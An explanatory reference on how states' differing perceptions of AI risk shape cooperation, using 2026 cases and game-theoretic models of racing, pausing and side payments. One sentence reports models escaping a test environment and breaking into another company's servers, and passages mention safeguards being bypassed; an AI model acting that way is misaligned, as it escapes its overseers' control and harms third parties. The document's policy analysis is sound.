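# How differences between states in perceived AI risk affect cooperation and security

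## What it means for states to see AI risks differently

Governments disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Officials in one capital may worry most about criminals who use AI to break into computer networks, while officials in another worry more about falling behind a rival. The disagreement matters for international rules because a state that sees little danger has little reason to accept limits on its own industry. A state's risk perception is the estimate of an AI danger's likelihood and harm that its decision-makers act on. A perception asymmetry is a difference between two states' estimates of the same danger. It is an open question whether such asymmetries drive what states do or only accompany rivalry and commercial interest.

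### The Kimi K3 test

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to make it an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. A week later, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well behind the best American ones. On 41 tasks built around real flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and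 its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it.

Readers can find those results reassuring or alarming. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the model's skill, low cost, open weights and lack of guardrails "alarmed national security officials" in Washington, and that the government weighed restrictions on Chinese models. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies in late July to remove products made by another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from their systems (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). Beijing, meanwhile, was promoting open models. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), cheap and capable open models such as Kimi K3 underpin China's AI diplomacy, including a new World AI Cooperation Organization whose 29 founding members all come from the Global South.

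Neither policy was simply a reaction to the test results. The American order named DeepSeek but not Moonshot, and China had decided to promote open models before the results were published. Britain helped run the test. In an earlier answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: China*, its government acknowledged that malicious users could remove the safeguards from open models, but it still left the choice of system to consumers and businesses.

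### Four kinds of disagreement

A split like this one could reflect several different disagreements, which people often treat as one. Governments may differ about how likely a harm is. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so officials can accept every figure from the test and still disagree about the odds of a real break-in. Opinions differ far more about the odds of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, observes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that some people regard AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect an explosion of superintelligence within a few years.

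States can also differ in how bad they think the harm would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe drawn from expert opinion. Two governments could both accept that figure but make different decisions because one considers the catastrophe worse. In one of the paper's scenarios, both states accept that a race will probably end in catastrophe, but they race anyway because each fears its rival's head start more.

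Governments also rank harms differently. Sullivan's list includes terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, military systems that start a war by accident, market crashes and AI that pursues aims its makers never intended. Beijing is deeply concerned about losing control over information and public opinion, according to i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging*, and its rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that official documents in the United States have made winning the AI race a matter of national security. Many poorer states may worry most about going without AI. The United Nations gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance. Tanner, Kerry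 and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

In June 2026, the United States and its ally France disagreed over access to AI because they ranked its risks differently. Both governments thought Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, was powerful, but Washington feared its spread, while Paris feared being without it. The US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the department acted after another company claimed to have broken through Mythos's safeguards. President Macron of France wanted broader access and, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics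 of AI access*, argued that Europe needed such tools to protect its critical infrastructure.

Blame is the remaining source of disagreement. On the day the Kimi K3 results appeared, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported an American official's charge that Moonshot had built the model by using banned chips and copying US models; Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) attributed the American reaction to fear of losing technological dominance. Neither side said much about the model's hacking scores. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that this happened on American chips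 in an American data center, so a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented it.

These distinctions matter because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Joint testing can narrow a disagreement about likelihood, but it does less for one about severity, which depends partly on what a government values. States that rank harms differently may be able to trade concessions, each giving way on the danger it cares less about. Disagreement about blame is difficult because two governments could be equally afraid of AI-assisted hacking and still quarrel, each holding the other responsible.

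### Exposure, and talk for effect

Sometimes states perceive the same danger but act differently because it threatens them unequally. The American order against DeepSeek cited servers located in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive US data. Officials in Beijing could agree with all of that and not be worried, because the data are American. The Chatham House comment on Britain makes a similar point about cost, arguing that a ban on Chinese open models would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. A government in that position has a reason to tolerate a risk it recognizes.

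Public statements are also a poor guide to how states see AI risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source", but he also called for risk awareness and control, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Some observers concluded from the call for open source that China had decided to ignore the dangers. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The order against DeepSeek followed within weeks, but the government did not publish it until October, so its announcements were a poor guide to the timing of American alarm.

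If an analyst infers what a state fears from the measures it takes, and then uses that fear to explain the same measures, the argument is circular. Testing the explanation requires independent evidence of what the state fears, such as internal assessments, interviews or surveys of officials.

### The claim, step by step

The claim examined here is that states disagree about how dangerous AI is and therefore differ in cooperation preference, meaning how much joint restraint, information sharing or common rules they want and what they would give up for them. These differences would lead them to adopt different security practices, meaning the measures each state takes or requires against AI dangers, such as testing, access limits, protection of model weights and rules for military use. This mismatch would then make AI harder to govern and cause more diplomatic disputes.

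*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. It would count against this view if states agreed on the danger but still wanted very different amounts of cooperation, or if a state's alarm rose after an incident but its support for common rules did not. Xiao thinks something close to this has already happened, because China and the United States share several worries, including loss of control in military systems, but have rarely turned them into practical cooperation.

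The step from cooperation preference to security practice looks weakest in theory. A frightened government may tighten testing at home whether or not it wants a treaty. Perception would then shape practice directly, and the wish to cooperate would have no effect. The step would also fail if states that disagreed about cooperation adopted similar measures, and there are hints of that. In October 2026, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, and China proposed a ban on exports of AI technology for generating malware. The dispute over DeepSeek was under way within days.

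If the chain holds, states with matching views and practices should reach agreement more easily and have fewer disputes. Sullivan describes a case that fits this poorly, in which the United States and China needed more than a year to agree that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle few reasonable people would dispute. The Mythos affair fits better, since different priorities led to different policies on access and then to a dispute among allies. It also suggests that the chain can run in reverse, with disputes affecting how states judge risk. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes the cutoff as adding to existing distrust of American technology, and such distrust will affect how governments judge the next American warning.

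### Rival explanations

A state's position in the AI race could explain much of this behavior even if fear of AI played no part. The state with the most capable AI gains by limiting access to its best models, while a state that is behind gains by giving models away to undercut the leader. If this explanation is right, China should share its models less freely as it catches up, and in October 2026 it did propose limits on exports of certain advanced models. But the draft also cites attacks on critical infrastructure, so fear of AI risks could explain it too.

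Economic interests can also influence how states describe AI risks. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes a government-backed project choosing a Chinese open model as its foundation. A state that hopes for more such customers has a motive to play down the dangers. American security arguments can serve commercial interests too. The Just Security essay recommends both public testing of Chinese models and tighter export controls to make the next Chinese model harder to build. Someone could sincerely hold both positions, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether security or commercial concerns motivate them.

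Xiao's preferred explanation is distrust, with each side asking whether a joint initiative would help the other. The two sides also disagree about where trust comes from. Western officials tend to think that rules and transparency build it gradually, while Chinese officials tend to want it before cooperation starts. Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the export controls as part of a longer feud between the Trump administration and Anthropic. The Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk, while Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations.

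These factors can also shape how states perceive risk. An official whose country profits from open models may sincerely come to believe that they are safe. A correlation between what states fear and what they do is therefore weak evidence that fear drives their actions. The informative cases are those in which a state's fears and interests favor different policies, such as when a frontrunner asks for limits on itself.

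### Restraint as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes some of these explanations precise. Suppose that states A and B can each either restrain their AI development or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
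| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other state does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining, so it races. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each state is making its best response to the other. This game has two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. It is a trust game because each state prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to restrain.

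If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 for both states, racing becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 4 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it because each state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

A state's perception of risk affects its payoffs. Suppose A comes to see its own racing as more dangerous and lowers both of its racing payoffs in the table by half a point. A now needs less trust in B, and will restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is above 25%. An asymmetry can undo this gain, however. If A's payoffs stay as they are in the table but B, which sees little danger, values racing alone at 5, B will race whatever A does. A's best response is then to race too, even though it is more worried than B.

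States can also lose trust in each other because of steps that neither meant as hostile. The political theorist John Herz, whom Xiao cites, called this the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps alarm another, which responds with its own, and both end up less safe. The United States withholds advanced chips from China on security grounds, but many in China see this as a plan to contain their country. Suspicions about AI are hard to clear up because, as Sullivan remarks, inspectors can count missiles, but counting algorithms, or working out everything one algorithm can do, is far harder. In the table's terms, each defensive step lowers the other side's estimate of the chance of restraint, until the two states are in a race that both wanted to avoid.

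### What different evidence can show

Formal models can show that one step of the chain follows from another under stated assumptions, and identify the payoffs at which it no longer does. They cannot show that any government has those payoffs. Experiments come closer to showing causation because researchers can change how dangerous one player believes AI to be while holding everything else fixed. But laboratory volunteers don't answer to voters or command armies, so their choices may differ from those of national leaders.

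Surveys and interviews measure perception most directly, but the few people whose estimates move policy are hard to reach and seldom fill in questionnaires. Official texts are easier to get but may be written for effect. The diplomatic record shows what states signed, refused or delayed, but rarely why, because trust, relative position and fear tend to shift together. States have to give something up to adopt security measures, so these reveal more than speeches do, although the order against DeepSeek could serve both data protection and industrial rivalry.

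Disputes over food, pollution and nuclear weapons have run for decades, long enough to compare what officials said with what they did. How far their lessons apply to AI is debatable. Sullivan lists several differences from nuclear arms control: competing private companies lead American AI development, the same model can be used for both science and war, and nuclear negotiators at least knew what kind of weapon they were dealing with.

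## Models of whether states pause or race

Most formal models of an AI race calculate whether two states would hold back if both had the same estimate of the danger. The models are simple enough that a reader can give the states different estimates and recalculate the result.

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each competitor in that model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Each competitor can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. The model gives a disaster a value of zero for every competitor, so no competitor can fear it more than another, or think it worse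 than getting nothing from the race.

### Two countries with the same view of the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

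Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a trust game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The gain is 1.6, so both countries race if c is 1, but restraint is possible if c is 2.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, with smaller returns in the meantime. Both countries can then keep holding back if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and their interim returns are higher when both hold back than when both race. Each holds back because, if it raced, the other would race in every later round.

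In all these versions, the two countries perceive the same benefit and risk. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their analysis, along with unequal payoffs and private information, but say only that such differences would change the countries' choices. A calculation made for this reference uses their payoffs to show how, giving each country its own c. In the example above, a country with a cost of 1 accelerates whatever its rival does. One accelerating country is enough to cause the cost of acceleration, so the rival suffers it whether or not it accelerates too. The rival's own c doesn't affect its decision, so it accelerates however worried it is. The less worried country's choice therefore determines what both do, whichever country it is.

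Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the main argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that powerful, they reply, would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Rivals who expected a state to gain this advantage would have a reason to attack its data centers first. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country. A state that understood these risks would want to race only if it expected its rival to race.

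Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

However, the paper describes a case in which a state races anyway. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. If Washington puts survival first, it will go ahead. If it put the chance of losing control at 25%, it would hold back. The trust game therefore depends on both governments being worried enough. The paper argues that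 they should be, but does not show that they are.

States also probably don't consider defeat and catastrophe equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same simplification in its model but notes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Correcting for this could make racing more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

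### How the moratorium model works

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that can pause work on superintelligence. It assigns separate values to defeat and catastrophe, which makes it better suited to studying differences in perceived risk. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. Losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. A catastrophe is a loss of C, the perceived harm from loss of control, which can be larger than 1.

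The frontrunner leads by a capability gap Δ. The symbol σ stands for technological uncertainty, and the larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With a gap of 0.1 and uncertainty of 0.1, P is 73%.

Each state also has a safety level s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The chance of catastrophe for everyone is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing also makes a state faster, by an amount the paper measures as B = (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5 with these numbers. This speed helps the laggard more. Racing while the other state pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, and the frontrunner's from 73% to 92%.

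A state's expected payoff combines these pieces. If p is its chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's, the payoff is

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The first bracket covers a win, which is either safe or catastrophic. The second covers a loss, where the rival's safety level determines the risk. Setting a state's payoff from pausing equal to its payoff from racing and solving for C gives four thresholds for how worried the state must be before it pauses. In these thresholds, s is the safety level of a racing state. A state pauses if its C is at least as high as the threshold.

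| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner** | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 |

If its rival pauses, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of getting −C instead of the prize W = 1, which is an expected loss of 0.15 × (1 + C). In return, it wins some races that it would otherwise have lost. These make up 21% of the frontrunner's wins and 57% of the laggard's. The frontrunner therefore pauses once the expected loss reaches 0.21, at C = 0.39, and the laggard once it reaches 0.57, at C = 2.79. If the rival races, the thresholds for C rise to 4.31 for the frontrunner and 13.42 for the laggard, because a state that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning and still faces the risk its rival creates.

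The paper sorts the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they play a trust game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same C for both states. With the settings above, they race if C is below 2.79, play a trust game if it is between 2.79 and 4.31, and pause if it is above 4.31. Subversion never occurs at this gap, because any C high enough to make the frontrunner pause alone is also high enough to make the laggard pause too. Subversion would require a gap above about 0.13.

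### Giving each state its own fear

The paper leaves unequal beliefs to future work but conjectures that they would affect whether pausing is rational. The calculation below, which is original to this report, uses the paper's formulas and settings but gives each state its own value of C, which the other state knows.

| Frontrunner's C | Laggard's C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Trust game |
| 1 | 3 | Trust game |
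| 2 | 2 | Both race |
| 3 | 1 | Both race |
| 5 | 1 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | 3 | Both pause |

Whether the states pause depends more on which one worries less than on the size of the difference. When the frontrunner's C is 1 and the laggard's is 3, a joint pause is possible. If these values are swapped, both states race, even though the difference is the same. The laggard's C of 1 is then below its threshold of 2.79, so it races whatever the frontrunner does. The frontrunner would prefer a joint pause but is not worried enough to pause alone.

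Disagreement about the risk can even make a pause possible. Two states that both have a C of 2 will race, but if the laggard has 3 and the frontrunner 1, they can agree to pause, even though their total worry is the same. In the RAND model, by contrast, the less worried country always decides for both. The countries in that model are equally capable, while here the laggard has more to gain by racing and so must be more worried before it will pause.

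The frontrunner's fear still matters, because it affects how much the frontrunner must trust the laggard before pausing. When both states have a C of 3, the frontrunner should pause if it thinks the laggard is at least 17% likely to pause. If the frontrunner's C falls to 1, that threshold rises to 69%. In either case, a laggard with a C of 3 must be 86% confident that the frontrunner will pause. Raising the laggard's C to 4 would cut that to 49%. One trust game can therefore be much harder to resolve than another.

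### Changing the settings

The settings are illustrative, and nobody has measured W, C or the capability gap for a real government. The next table, also calculated for this reference, changes one setting at a time. Each pair in the headings lists the frontrunner's C first, then the laggard's.

| Setting | Laggard joins a pause at | 3 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
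| Original | 2.79 | Trust game | Trust game | Both race | Frontrunner pauses alone |
| W = 0.7 | 1.65 | Both pause | Trust game | Frontrunner pauses alone | Frontrunner pauses alone |
| No gap | 1.59 | Trust game | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| Gap of 0.3 | 3.93 | Frontrunner pauses alone | Frontrunner pauses alone | Frontrunner pauses alone | Frontrunner pauses alone |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 1.19 | Both pause | Both pause | Frontrunner pauses alone | Frontrunner pauses alone |

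When the states are at parity, it doesn't matter which one is less worried, as in the RAND model. At a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses even if it has no fear of catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway, so a joint pause depends entirely on the laggard. In these settings, a worried frontrunner and an unworried laggard never do better at reaching a joint pause than an unworried frontrunner and a worried laggard.

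A lower W makes pausing easier for both states. If W fell to about 0.53, even a laggard with a C of 1 would join a pause. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, which is a reason to think that W is below 1. If it could not, the losers might catch up, and losing would be less frightening. But states in the model act on what their governments believe about W, and the same paper quotes the American AI Action Plan of 2025, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

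The 15% risk is a weak point of the model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* derives it from surveys of AI researchers. Their median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to comparably bad outcomes. An earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 15% figure is a reasonable compromise between these, but the surveys measured how dangerous researchers expect advanced AI to be, while the model requires an estimate of how much racing between states adds to that danger. The model also assumes that a paused project is perfectly safe.

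The results depend considerably on the assumed risk from racing. The laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises from 2.79 to 4.75 if that risk is 5%, and falls to 1.32 if it is 30%. The frontrunner's threshold for pausing alone rises with the risk, from 2.31 at 5% to 10.98 at 30%. This is because the model ties speed to risk, so a rival that takes bigger risks is also more likely to win.

States may also disagree about the risk itself. Suppose the speed gained by racing stays the same, but each state makes its own estimate of the risk. A laggard with a C of 3 joins a pause only if it puts the risk of racing at 14.2% or more. With a C of 1, the threshold is 28%. The trust game between two states with a C of 3 therefore collapses if the laggard puts the risk at 14% instead of 15%, and few governments could estimate it that precisely.

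The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. It cites a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. It also cites new government safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023. These are signs of growing worry, but C measures worry relative to the value of winning, and a government can become both more afraid of AI and more determined to win. Much of the evidence also comes from the United States and Britain, and if the United States is the frontrunner, its rival's fears matter more. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

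### When more fear means more racing

In the moratorium model, a state that becomes more worried is more willing to pause. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that fear may make no difference, or may even speed up the race. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a ruinous loss D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

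- for the state that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that waits: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a state waits. Tan models the end of a race already under way, in which a state that waits lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Tan's result is therefore most relevant to governments that consider a rival's deployment certain, and less relevant to those that think they can still influence the rival.

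Tan then supposes that each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The D terms no longer cancel, and deploying first gains an extra value of D × (own π − rival's π). A state now deploys once V reaches

[I − D × (own π − rival's π)] / own π.

Suppose I is 1 and a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 60%. If D is 0, the state deploys when V reaches 1.25. If D is 2, it deploys when V reaches 0.75, and if D is 5, it deploys at once. The more the state fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, because it wants to keep a rival whose system it considers less safe from deploying first.

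Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still race, because each is convinced that the other would cause it. Warnings about the scale of the danger would strengthen this motive to race, while evidence about the rival's safety practices could weaken it. Tan's examples of such reasoning come from company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, so it remains to be shown that governments think this way.

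### Races with more than one move

In the moratorium model, each state chooses once. Real governments can watch their rivals and change course, which may make restraint easier or harder. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated choices could support restraint. Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike each intensify the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

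How well states can observe each other may explain part of the difference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good, and notes that the model may also apply to states. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a predictable point, because the first to stop knows that the other will then want to stop too. If they learn of it slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. In one example, the companies may never choose to stop if each takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that the other has stopped. Doubling the danger in the paper's formula raises this threshold to 35 units. The example assumes an extreme initial danger, with disaster arriving after one unit of racing on average, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

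Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger, much as a government might suspect that a foreign leadership doesn't care about the risk. Their formulas imply that, with an average detection delay of two units of time, the companies race until disaster if they put the chance that the rival is willing to stop below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Above 17%, endless racing between two willing companies becomes less likely as trust grows. Faster detection can backfire at middling levels of trust, because each company loses less by waiting for proof and so prefers the other to stop first.

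*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which companies can develop at any speed, rather than only race or stop, while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and in between either can happen. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research while the follower races to catch up.

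A leader's decision to pause alone looks better in the pacing model than in the moratorium model. In the moratorium model, a follower that keeps racing may win and cause a catastrophe. In the pacing model, a follower adds no danger while it is behind the leader, so the leader's pause can be the first stage of joint restraint. However, the leader has to give up its lead, which a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may refuse to do. Pacing also becomes harder if companies can hide their latest advances. In both models, the two sides have the same view of the danger, so neither model shows what happens when the follower is less worried than the leader.

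### Who decides within a state

All of these results assume that each player is a single decision-maker with settled views. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a country's policy comes out of many smaller contests, such as American elections, which can reward short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

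The thresholds suggest that a change of government could end a pause. Suppose a laggard has joined a pause under a government with a C of 3. If a government with a C of 2.5 replaces it, the pause ends, even though the new leaders still consider a catastrophe two and a half times as bad as a safe win is good. A lasting pause has to survive every change of leadership, so the least worried government likely to take office is a better guide to whether a pause will last than the current one.

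Companies may also see the risk differently from their governments. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. If these executives are sincere, the frontrunner's companies might accept a joint pause before its government does. But the calculations above suggest that the laggard's willingness to pause is harder to secure, and American executives cannot agree to a pause on the laggard's behalf.

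### Misjudging the other state's fear

The calculations with unequal C assume that each state knows how worried the other is. Suppose instead that both have a C of 3 but the frontrunner believes that the laggard's is 1. The frontrunner expects the laggard to race, so it races too. The laggard either anticipates this and races, or pauses and gets its worst payoff. Both states want a joint pause and would keep to it, but the frontrunner's mistake about how worried the laggard is prevents it.

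The opposite mistake, overestimating a rival's caution, hurts the state that makes it but lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the frontrunner has a C of 3 and pauses because it believes the laggard's C is also 3. The laggard's C is really 1, so it races. Compared with a joint race, the frontrunner's expected payoff falls from 0.17 to 0.10. The chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to 9%, because the frontrunner still has a 38% chance of winning safely.

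The laggard's fear is also harder to prove than the frontrunner's. The laggard needs to know only that the frontrunner's C is above 0.39 to see that a joint pause is possible, whereas the frontrunner needs to know that the laggard's C is above 2.79. An unworried laggard also has a strong reason to pretend to be worried. With a C of 1, it expects a payoff of 0.44 if it races while the frontrunner pauses, compared with 0.08 if both race. A laggard's expressions of alarm are therefore weak evidence of its fear, even when they are sincere.

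A laggard that is truly worried would have to show it by doing something an unworried one would be unwilling to do, such as accepting inspections of its data centers. Alternatively, the frontrunner could pay the laggard to pause, which would make the laggard's fears less important. A more worried frontrunner can also tolerate more doubt, since with a C of 3 it needs only a 17% chance that the laggard will pause. Experiments are a better way than algebra to test whether real decision-makers would take such a chance.

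## Models of aid, side payments and the cost of an agreement

A frontrunner that doubts whether the laggard fears losing control of AI can offer it a side payment to pause. A side payment is something of value, such as money, market access or technology, that a state gives a reluctant party in return for accepting an agreement. The less the laggard fears a catastrophe, the larger the payment has to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not consider payments, but its formulas can be used to estimate how large they would have to be.

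### The price of a laggard's pause

The calculations below are original to this reference. They keep the earlier settings (a capability gap of 0.1, uncertainty of 0.1, a winner's advantage W of 1 and a 15% risk from racing) and measure payoffs in units of a safe win. If the frontrunner pauses, a laggard that puts the harm from loss of control, C, at 1 expects 0.44 from racing. If the laggard pauses too, it wins 27% of the time, always safely, so it expects 0.27. It therefore needs compensation worth about 0.17 to stick to a pause.

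| Laggard's C | Payoff from racing | Payoff from pausing | Payment needed | Chance of detection that would replace the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | None | None needed |

A frontrunner with a C of 2 would still gain from a joint pause after making any of these payments. It expects 0.73 from a joint pause and 0.32 from a joint race, so a pause is worth 0.41 to it. If its C were 1, the pause would be worth 0.26, which is more than the 0.17 that a laggard with the same C requires.

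The payment of 0.17 offsets the laggard's incentive to agree to a pause and then race in secret. The laggard already prefers a joint pause to a joint race, from which it expects only 0.08 when C is 1. Good monitoring could replace the payment. If the frontrunner detected the secret racing at once and resumed racing itself, the laggard would get 0.08 instead of 0.44, so a 47% chance of detection would be enough to deter it without any payment.

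That threat works only if the frontrunner would race again. A frontrunner with a C above 4.31 would rather pause alone, so the laggard has no reason to believe the threat. A very frightened frontrunner may therefore have to pay where a moderately frightened one could rely on monitoring.

Either side can cheat, depending on when the frontrunner pays. If it pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and race. If it pays at the end, it can race while the laggard pauses, then refuse to pay. A frontrunner with a C of 1 expects 0.65 from cheating this way, compared with 0.56 from pausing and paying 0.17. Its promise to pause and pay is believable only if its C is at least 1.6. Paying in installments would limit how much either side could gain by cheating at any one time.

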